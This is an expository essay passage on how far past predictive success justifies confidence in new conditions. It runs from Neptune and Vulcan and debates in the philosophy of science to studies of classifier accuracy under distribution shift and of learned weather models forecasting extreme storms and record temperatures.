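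Closeness to the Sun mattered most. In the 1840s, people who doubted Newton's law suspected that it failed at great distances, because Uranus, a distant planet, was straying from its predicted orbit. Bessel had tested whether gravity depended on a body's material. Distance and material were sensible guesses about where the law might fail, but both were wrong.

It is also hard to call Mercury a new condition. The planet had been part of the law's record from the beginning, and the law seemed to hold until measurements were accurate enough to show that it failed. Von Glasersfeld mentions the telescope among the inventions that produced experiences beyond the range of existing theories. More accurate timing had the same effect for Mercury. A record of success therefore needs a margin of error, because it may show only that the predictions were right to within the accuracy of the measurements.

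### Would Neptune have been a miracle?

Von Glasersfeld (1991), in *Questions and Answers about Radical Constructivism*, denied that even very accurate predictions show that our picture of reality matches the real world. Hilary Putnam had argued the opposite in 1975, saying that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Realists give most weight to novel predictions, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit facts already known. Neptune is a very good example for them because Newton devised his law without knowing that the planet existed, and a one-in-200 coincidence is a poor explanation of what Galle saw.

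But under the Law of Likelihood, the discovery favored Newton's theory only over rivals that made it less probable. It was strong evidence against the idea that gravity follows a quite different rule at Uranus's distance, but no evidence against general relativity, whose prediction for Neptune's position differs from Newton's by far less than any telescope of 1846 could measure. A realist can accept this and say that Newton's theory was approximately true. That seems right, but then the argument supports only approximate predictions. An approximately true theory can easily be wrong by 1%, and the dispute in 1859 was about less than 1%. Putnam's argument could therefore be sound and still give no reason to expect a planet inside Mercury's orbit.

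Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the success of science is no miracle, because theories compete and only the successful ones survive. His argument is close to von Glasersfeld's account of viability, with theories in place of organisms. It explains well enough why the theories in textbooks fit the observations that people used to select them, but it doesn't explain why Newton's law led to the discovery of Neptune, since nobody had selected the law for its ability to find planets beyond Uranus.

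Van Fraassen's point has some force against how people tell the story. If they remember the successful predictions and forget the others, any theory will look miraculous. Le Verrier predicted two unseen planets from the same law, but arguments for realism usually mention only Neptune. Even so, the chance of at least one such success in two random attempts is about 1 in 100, so luck is still a bad explanation for the successful prediction of Neptune.

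In 1981 Larry Laudan argued against the realists by listing theories that had been successful in their day and that scientists later gave up, among them the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and several theories of an ether. Realists answered that many of these had made no striking novel predictions. Newton's theory had made such predictions, and physicists replaced it anyway. They kept its equations as an approximation for weak gravity and low speeds, and dropped the idea of a force that acts instantly across empty space. An engineer needs only the equations. To identify which parts of a successful theory will last, realists usually ask which parts its successful predictions depended on, but this is much easier to answer afterwards. For example, Le Verrier's calculation used the wrong distance for Neptune, and only the planet's discovery showed that the distance was wrong and that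 the error had hardly mattered.

Kyle Stanford's 2006 objection fits Mercury best. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, and Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that later scientists accepted. Le Verrier worked by elimination both times. His list included the correct explanation in 1846. In 1859 astronomers could consider a planet, a swarm of small bodies, a heavier Venus or an altered force law, but all of these were wrong. Nobody could have added the correct explanation then, because much of the geometry Einstein needed was in a lecture that Bernhard Riemann gave in 1854 but that wasn't published until 1868.

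### Popper's report and Salmon's question

Karl Popper thought that no amount of success makes a theory probable. He called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", but its degree of corroboration is a report on its past performance and does not indicate how it will perform in future. On this view, the discovery of Neptune strongly corroborated Newton's law because the prediction could easily have failed, but it gave no grounds for expecting the law's next prediction to succeed.

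Wesley Salmon objected in 1981 that people also need predictions to decide what to do. On 23 September 1846, Galle had to decide where to point the telescope. If the past success of Newton's mechanics was no evidence about what he would see, why should he follow Le Verrier's letter rather than point it at random? Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, agrees with Salmon that anyone who keeps strictly to Popper's rules cannot make scientific predictions.

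Popper answered that acting on the best-tested theory is rational because there is nothing more rational to do, even though we can't rely on the theory. Salmon did not think this was enough, since "best-tested" still describes the past. David Miller defended Popper by giving up the demand for positive reasons. On Miller's view, a person looks for faults in each proposal and acts on one that has survived.

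This works if criticism eliminates all proposals but one. Criticism usually leaves many. One could write a "grue"-like law of gravity that agreed with every observation made before that evening and put the new planet on the other side of the sky. To prefer Newton's law, Galle would need to think that contrived laws are less likely to be right, or that surviving tests is a sign of being near the truth. Imre Lakatos, who had learned much from him, urged Popper to accept an assumption like the second. Salmon seems to have the better of this argument, because Popper's account describes very well how scientists find out that they are wrong but doesn't give Galle a reason to look where Newton's law predicted.

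### Facts about the domain

John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases countless instances without an exception establish very little. Norton's answer, which he calls the material theory of induction, is that there are no universal rules of induction and that facts about the subject matter justify each inference. The same number of successes can therefore justify a great deal in one field and almost nothing in another. Chemists who have measured the melting point of a few pure samples of bismuth can state it for all bismuth, because samples of one element generally agree in such properties. They can't do the same for wax, because the name covers many different mixtures.

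One objection is that the licensing facts are general too. "Samples of one element agree" goes beyond the samples anyone has tested, so it needs support from another induction, which needs a further fact to license it. Norton replies that this chain leads to other results in science, many of which support one another, rather than to ever more general principles. Scientists may assume a fact provisionally, provided that they later find independent support for it.

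His critics object that the justification is still circular, however many results support one another. That may be a fair objection if the aim is to answer Hume. It matters less to someone who accepts that science has established a good deal and wants to know how far one particular result extends.

Norton's account of provisional assumptions fits both cases. Le Verrier had to assume that Newton's law held at Uranus to calculate where Neptune was. Galle's observation of Neptune supported that assumption 23 days after Le Verrier published the orbit. In 1859 Le Verrier made the same assumption for Mercury, but no observation supported it.

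### Advice for 1846 and 1859

Almost any of these philosophers could have advised astronomers to look for a planet in both years. An astronomer can look for a planet without believing it exists, and Galle's search for Neptune took one evening with a good star chart. The philosophers' positions differ on how confident an astronomer should have been of finding something and what to conclude when a search found nothing.

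A realist would have been confident in Newton's theory in 1846 and probably more confident in 1859, after Neptune had been found. Van Fraassen disagrees with realists, but he holds that to accept a theory is to believe that it fits everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. An astronomer who accepted Newton's theory in that sense would also have expected Vulcan, or something like it.

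Stanford would have advised astronomers to remember that the true explanation might be one nobody had thought of. That would have been good advice in 1859, but it would have sounded equally good in 1846, when it was unnecessary, and his argument gives no way to tell the two cases apart. Von Glasersfeld's view has the same limitation, since he could have said both times that the law had been viable so far.

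Popper's advice on when to stop would have been the most useful. He allowed scientists to rescue a theory with an extra hypothesis if it had new, testable consequences. Vulcan qualified because a planet that close to the Sun should sometimes pass in front of it. By his standard, a swarm of bodies too small to see was a worse hypothesis because it would have been much harder to refute. Astronomers should have been suspicious of switching from Vulcan to a swarm after each failed search.

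Of these theories, only Norton's recommends different degrees of confidence in the two planets, based on facts known at the time. Halley's comet, which travels farther out than Neptune, had returned in 1835 within days of the predicted date, which was some independent evidence that Newton's law held beyond Uranus. A dim planet that far out could also easily have gone unnoticed. Close to the Sun, the only planet available to test the law was Mercury, whose orbit didn't fit the predictions. Laskar reports that Le Verrier himself thought it odd that nobody had seen the supposed planet Vulcan in transit. These facts justified less confidence in Vulcan than in Neptune, but they were far from enough reason to expect a new theory of gravity. People also remembered that Le Verrier had found Neptune in 1846 by trusting Newton's law, which made Vulcan seem more plausible. He was still searching for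 Vulcan in the last years of his life.

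## Classifiers scored on new test sets

Machine-learning researchers can measure how often past success carries over to new conditions by training thousands of classifiers and scoring each one on familiar data and then on unfamiliar data. Neptune and Mercury can't show this, because astronomers had only one law of gravity and one solar system to test it on. Under many changes in the data, a classifier's first score predicts its second, sometimes to within a percentage point. Under others, the first score predicts almost nothing, or the classifiers that did better on the familiar data do worse on the new data.

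### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, scoring their models on the same test pictures each time. They might simply have tuned the models to those pictures. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, taking pictures from the same sources as the originals and copying the labelling procedure as closely as they could.

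Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept almost the same order, and on ImageNet a simple formula (in percentages) gave each one's new accuracy fairly well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

ResNet-152, a widely used network, had scored 78.3% on the old test. The formula gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and its actual score was 67.0%. (Recht and colleagues used this network, among others, to fit the formula, so the match is less impressive than a forecast would be.)

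The slope of 1.11 is evidence against the tuning explanation. If later models scored high because of tuning on the old pictures, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new pictures, but it grew slightly. The experiment could not rule out that tuning made every model lose about the same number of points.

Recht and colleagues suspected instead that the pictures caused the drop in accuracy. Paid annotators had looked at grids of candidates and selected those that showed a given object, and the models were more accurate on pictures that more annotators had selected. On a test set of the most often selected pictures, average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test. On the main new test set, which the team had tried to match to the original's selection rates, it was 11.8 points lower.

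In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching had gone wrong because the selection rates came from small groups of annotators and were noisy. Some new pictures had high rates by luck, which they compare to a few fair coins in a large pile landing heads ten times in a row and passing for two-headed ones. With 40 annotators per picture, the average rate was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from harder pictures that a careful team had taken to be equally hard. People can make the same mistake when they say that a system will face the same conditions as before.

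### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts. They trained many different models on one distribution, scored each on held-out data from it and on data from a second distribution, and plotted one score against the other. The study covered more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures.

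The points often lay very close to a line. R², which is 1 when a line fits perfectly and 0 when it explains none of the variation, was 0.997 for another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, scored on the region where each model did worst. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.88 among models that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 among those that had not. In the experiments where the points lay closest to a line, training a model for longer or on more data from the same source moved its point only along the line.

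A straight line through raw percentages works less well for weak models. An older method called Fisher vectors scored 35.1% on the original ImageNet test. The formula above predicts 18.8% on the new one, but the score was 24.1%. Both teams got a better fit by converting accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which says how many standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve one must go to have that share of the curve below. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

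$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + v$$

Two models are enough to draw such a line. ResNet-152 went from 78.3% to 67.0%, which is 0.782 to 0.440 on the probit scale. The early network AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%, or 0.164 to −0.151. The line through these two points has u = 0.955 and v = −0.307. Fisher vectors start at −0.383, so the line puts them at 0.955 × (−0.383) − 0.307 = −0.673, which converts back to 25%. That is only a point above their actual accuracy, although both models used to draw the line were much more accurate than Fisher vectors.

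Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

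On the probit scale, accuracy on every test set then rises in a straight line with skill, so the accuracies on any two test sets form a straight line when plotted against each other. The slope of that line can't be negative because it is a ratio of two square roots. The model assumes that accuracy on both test sets depends on the same kind of skill, so a downward slope would mean this assumption is false.

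Miller and colleagues proved a related result for simple classifiers on artificial data. If the shift moves the data in a random direction, unrelated to anything the classifiers learned, the two accuracies fall close to a line when the inputs have many dimensions. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that destroys the pattern. (General bounds on error after a shift limit only how far apart the two accuracies can be.)

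A model's score on the familiar test set becomes good evidence of how it will do in a new condition only after somebody has collected and labelled data from that condition and scored several other models to draw the line. The first classifier to enter a condition has no such line, because one model's record is not enough to draw it.

### Lines that break or reverse

Miller and colleagues also found a medical task in which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not fall along a line. The task uses Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the classifier has to detect whether an image contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue.

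Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the same images. They took ten copies of one network that differed only in the random seed of their original training, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the retrained versions that scored slightly higher at the familiar hospitals scored lower at the new one. This pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled all ten copies and kept only the versions retrained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

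A reversal can happen when a feature goes with the right answer in the familiar data but with a wrong answer in the new data. Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, and the new photographs swap the backgrounds. The more a classifier relies on the background, the better it does on the first set and the worse it does on the second. Mild shifts leave most such features unchanged, so classifiers that score higher on the familiar data still tend to score higher on the new data. Larger shifts usually make more of these features misleading, though Teney and colleagues call this ordering of shifts informal.

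Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to what the image showed. With correct labels, the networks that did better on familiar images also did better on new ones. When the researchers corrupted half the labels at random and trained the networks to fit every label, including the wrong ones, the relation turned negative. Networks that stopped short of a perfect fit still showed a positive but weaker relation. To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the object. Relying on these details may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift in the data can change many of them at once. In a simulation, adding training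 data always raised accuracy on familiar data, but when some of the labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy after the shift.

In those image experiments, a misleading clue without wrong labels did not reverse the line. Teney and colleagues proved that such a clue can reverse it in a simple linear case if the shift is large, so wrong labels are probably one cause among several.

A positive correlation across all the new data can also hide a negative one on much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four collections and the new ones from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. The researchers then searched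 the new images for a subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which it was −0.60. Accuracy on the other 23% must have risen steeply with familiar accuracy for the overall average to rise too.

Anyone who searches for a bad subset can expect to find a small one by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the reversed subset varied a lot, and in a collection of photographs and drawings it was less than a tenth of the new images. On the X-rays, models with better overall scores did worse on patients with disease of the lining of the lungs, so a hospital would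 have been wrong to prefer those models for these patients.

The researchers found no reversals for models trained on captioned pictures without extra training on the task. On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.94. But both sets of images may have been equally new to these models or, since many of the collections are public, equally familiar.

### Copies with equal scores

Teney and colleagues compared copies of one network that scored similarly at the familiar hospitals but differently at the new one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, traced this kind of divergence to underspecification. To test a training procedure for it, they repeated the training, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting point. They checked that the held-out scores agreed and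 then ran stress tests.

Some of these tests score subgroups separately or use data from a shifted source. Others change one thing in a single input to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. If the copies' scores differ widely, the training procedure is underspecified. If all the copies fail in the same way, the more likely cause is a conflict between the training data and the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict cancer in the training images, so any copy trained for the best score would have learned to use it.

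They found evidence of underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language and health records. Boglioni and colleagues found a large spread between language models when they trained a mid-sized version of OPT on 128 sentence pairs in three separate runs. The model averaged 94.3% on familiar pairs, with a spread of 1.3 points between runs, but 68.8% on pairs from science questions, with a spread of 13.3 points. The weather models that get equal global scores raise the same problem.

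When training is underspecified, a developer can run the same procedure twice, get a system like Broad from the earlier example the first time and one like Narrow the second, and be unable to tell them apart by their held-out scores. One copy passing a stress test is therefore weak evidence about the next copy, even if the developers changed only the seed. D'Amour and colleagues think that developers can often choose the better copies without losing any held-out accuracy. That holds when the copies are tied on held-out accuracy, but under a reversal like the one Teney and colleagues found, the best system for the new hospital isn't among those with the highest scores on familiar data.

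### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that receives a classifier usually has plenty of its own images but no labels for them, so it can't measure the classifier's accuracy on them directly. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating that accuracy from the classifier's answers alone.

Most methods for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data use its confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. The first takes the classifier's accuracy on familiar data and subtracts any fall in average confidence. If a classifier was right 90% of the time on familiar data with an average confidence of 94%, and its average confidence on the new data is 84%, the estimate is 90 − (94 − 84) = 80%. The second sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar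 cases above it equals the accuracy on familiar data, here 90%. The estimate is then the share of new cases above the same threshold.

Both methods go wrong when a classifier is confidently mistaken. Deng and colleagues also measure how evenly the classifier's answers are spread over the possible classes. A classifier that confidently puts nearly everything into two classes out of ten is probably getting many answers wrong. But this measure is less reliable when some classes are much more common than others in the new data.

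*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. It reports that when models' accuracies on familiar and new data follow a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree on familiar and new data also follow a line, with nearly the same slope. Researchers can then fit the line using agreement and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

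Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 new datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 for a perfectly reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
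| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet pictures | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| Satellite photographs from other years | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. On the Camelyon17 images, though, a hospital that used it to choose a model would tend to choose one of the worse ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause when many methods fail together. For example, classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities learn that blond hair goes with women, and then classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence. When the researchers scored single categories of pictures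 that had no such misleading clue, most methods worked again.

The measure that Deng and colleagues found most reliable, which combines confidence and spread, was effective on only 7 of the 29 datasets. Its success in their experiments evidently depended on which models and datasets they used. Past success is therefore limited evidence for these methods too, and a hospital without labels can't easily tell whether they work on its data.

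### From one new test to the next

Testing a system in one new condition gives direct evidence about that condition only. In work released in December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues examined how far such a result extends to other new conditions. They used two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained each model on one of two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on the other and on six more.

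The raw scores suggest at first that some models are simply better. Within the OPT family, for example, the largest model had the highest average on most of the collections. The comparison between families is less tidy:

| Trained on SNLI | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

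OLMo2 scored slightly better than the other model on the familiar pairs, 16 points worse on the science questions of SciTail, and 20 points better on PAWS. Someone who compared the two only on SciTail would have chosen the worse model for PAWS.

Scores on two new collections may also rise together just because the model is getting better at the task. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues scored each model repeatedly during training. For each new collection, they fitted a curve that predicts its score from the familiar score at the same moment. They then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. Suppose a familiar score of 90% predicts 80% on collection A and 60% on collection B, and the model gets 84% and 57%. The differences are +4 and −3 percentage points. The correlation between the two lists of differences over the training run is a partial correlation. If it is positive,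 the model tends to do better than expected on both collections at the same times.

The sign of the partial correlation varied with both the pair of test sets and the model. Larger models did not have stronger correlations, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference. These results therefore could not be used to list which tests can substitute for one another.

A partial correlation is a narrow measure, however. It tracks one model's ups and downs during training with general improvement removed, and general improvement may be the main reason that one success predicts another. A model could have a negative partial correlation between two collections and still score 95% on both. The researchers also could not establish whether the models had seen some of the test pairs before. So the study shows only that any evidence beyond the familiar score depends on the model and the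 pair of tests, not that passing one new test is no evidence about the next.

We would expect that if each test exposes reliance on particular features. Many sentence pairs in PAWS share nearly all their words but differ in meaning because of word order. A model that judges mainly by shared words could pass a test of ordinary sentences from a new source, where shared words are often a good clue, and then do no better than guessing on PAWS. So passing the first test doesn't help distinguish a model that understands word order from one that ignores it. Passing is evidence that the model has learned more than the habits of its original source, so it is also some evidence that the model will do well on later tests with new sources. A tester with time for only one more test should therefore change something that the first test kept the same.

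## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Researchers usually test classifiers on whatever new data they can collect, but weather researchers can choose more exactly what to keep out of a model's training data. They have detailed records covering several decades, so they can leave out the strongest storms, train a model on the rest, and test how well it forecasts a storm of the kind they left out.

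A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere, uses the equations for the motion of air to calculate its state a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the day it is forecasting. Those equations stay the same when a temperature passes the highest on record. But these models also need approximate rules for processes too small to calculate, such as the growth of individual clouds. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that rules that work in most weather may be less accurate in extreme weather.

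A learned weather model also moves forward in steps, but it gets each step from past examples. A neural network called FourCastNet takes 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, over the whole globe and produces the same variables six hours later:

$$x(t + 6\text{ h}) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. Feeding each output back in as the next input gives a five-day forecast after 20 steps. The training examples come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

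Learned models run thousands of times faster than physics-based ones and are now usually more accurate on average. One of them, GraphCast, beat the most detailed single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that learned models still depend on physics-based models for most of their training data and starting conditions.

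### Twenty-five models and twenty storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 25 versions of FourCastNet to test whether it could learn about the strongest hurricanes from weaker ones. They measured a storm's strength by sea-level air pressure, which is normally a little over 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) and falls as a storm strengthens.

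Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole world's weather. From the snapshots for 1979 to 2015, the researchers removed every one with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all the tropical storms in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-step hurricane scale. Because a model might do worse simply from having less data, they also made a control set by removing the same number of snapshots at random while keeping all those with strong tropical storms. Two further training sets each lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin.

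They trained five models on each set, each starting from different random numbers. Training took about a week per model on four processors. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly equivalent to Category 5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, to allow for errors in measuring the atmosphere.

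| Snapshots removed from training | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter, at random, but none with strong tropical storms | About as good as with all the data |
| All with strong tropical storms | Storms stopped strengthening near 980 hPa |
| Those with strong storms in the tropical Western Pacific | Much better there than with no strong tropical storms |
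| Those with strong storms in the tropical North Atlantic | Much better there than with no strong tropical storms |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from models trained without such storms, Lee first weakened and then slowly strengthened again, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started these models from storms already below the 988 hPa limit, the forecast storms weakened towards pressures found in the training data. A few of these models' forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

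As with underspecified classifiers, the usual scores did not reveal this failure. The models trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms, and they were about as good at forecasting the paths of the Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues consider this kind of failure especially dangerous because the model forecasts a moderate storm with no sign that anything is wrong.

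### Which other storms helped

The models that failed had been trained on very low pressures, since their training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, some as low as in a Category 5 hurricane.

But those storms work differently. A hurricane gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses in rising air, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In the tropics, lower pressure goes with much stronger wind, whereas in the middle latitudes the wind is often light even where the pressure is very low. FourCastNet has to forecast all its variables together, so examples of how pressure and wind develop in a winter storm are little help in forecasting a hurricane.

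Training on strong Atlantic hurricanes did help models forecast strong storms in the Western Pacific. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast that every test storm there would strengthen, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. On 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs contain indirect information about location, so a network could have learned that strong storms occur only in the Atlantic. Hurricanes in both oceans work in the same way, which helps explain why the models did not learn this. Norton thinks this kind of fact justifies an induction.

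The models that forecast the storms well had not learned everything about how hurricanes work. Above the layer of air slowed by the ground or sea, a hurricane comes close to satisfying

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the circling wind, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side represents the pull towards the low pressure at the centre, and the right side the effects that balance it. Storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecast storms did not, whether or not the models had trained on strong hurricanes. The models with all the data therefore got the strength of the storms roughly right using combinations of wind and pressure that real hurricanes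 don't have. In von Glasersfeld's terms, they fitted without matching. And since both groups broke the rule about equally, breaking it can't explain why only one group failed.

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early learned model, partly because it took little enough compute to train 25 times. They expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in the same basic way, but they did not test this. They also leave open whether models could learn other extremes, such as heatwaves, from weaker examples.

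### Broken records

Researchers can also wait for weather more extreme than any in the training data, rather than withholding data from training. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into cells a quarter of a degree across. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

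The researchers compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's detailed single forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three beat it on wind. But HRES beat all three on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme local value in training. HRES's errors grew much less.

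Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Other researchers have since offered another explanation for much of the pattern.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose that on each of 100 days the available evidence gives a one-in-ten chance of 42 °C and a nine-in-ten chance of 36 °C. One forecaster predicts the mean, 36.6 °C, which gives the smallest average squared error. Another predicts 42 °C every day. If we judge both only on the ten days that turned out hot, the first is wrong by 5.4 °C each time and the second is exactly right, because we have left out the second forecaster's 90 false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma: choosing cases by their outcome rewards forecasters who exaggerate.

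Developers usually train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, without averaging.

The dilemma can also make errors grow with the margin. Suppose actual temperatures follow a bell curve around a forecast that is right on average, with standard deviation σ. On days when the temperature ends up more than c standard deviations above the forecast, the forecast is too low by an average of

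$$\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

where φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the share of it below c. If σ is 2 °C, the average shortfall is 3.1 °C on days more than 2 °C above the forecast, 4.7 °C on days more than 4 °C above it, and 6.6 °C on days more than 6 °C above it. This forecaster has made no mistake at all, but the errors look as though they come from a model that can't extrapolate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, make this argument against reading a structural limit into the growing errors.

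Physics-based forecasts show the same effect. The European Centre also runs its model about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that HRES had much smaller errors on heat records than the average of that ensemble. Both come from the same equations, so the difference can't be due to learning from past data. Averaging makes a forecast look worse on records even when the model behind it can extrapolate.

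Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and tried to address it in several ways. They reported errors over all the weather as well as on records. They counted both false alarms and misses, and shifted the forecasts up and down to see whether a less cautious version of a learned model would do better. HRES still had fewer false alarms for a given share of records caught. Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. This last check avoids the dilemma, but it covered only one learned model.

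These steps answer the simplest form of the objection, but other reasonable ways of scoring give different winners. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted every model's single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them, using the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts. This corrects a model that forecasts 38 °C whenever 41 °C is likely. Scored this way, GraphCast beat HRES on records for every variable and lead time. The correction used the same year's outcomes that it was scored on, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, not how well anyone could have used it at the time. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that HRES's clear lead on records was specific to a score that ignores false alarms.

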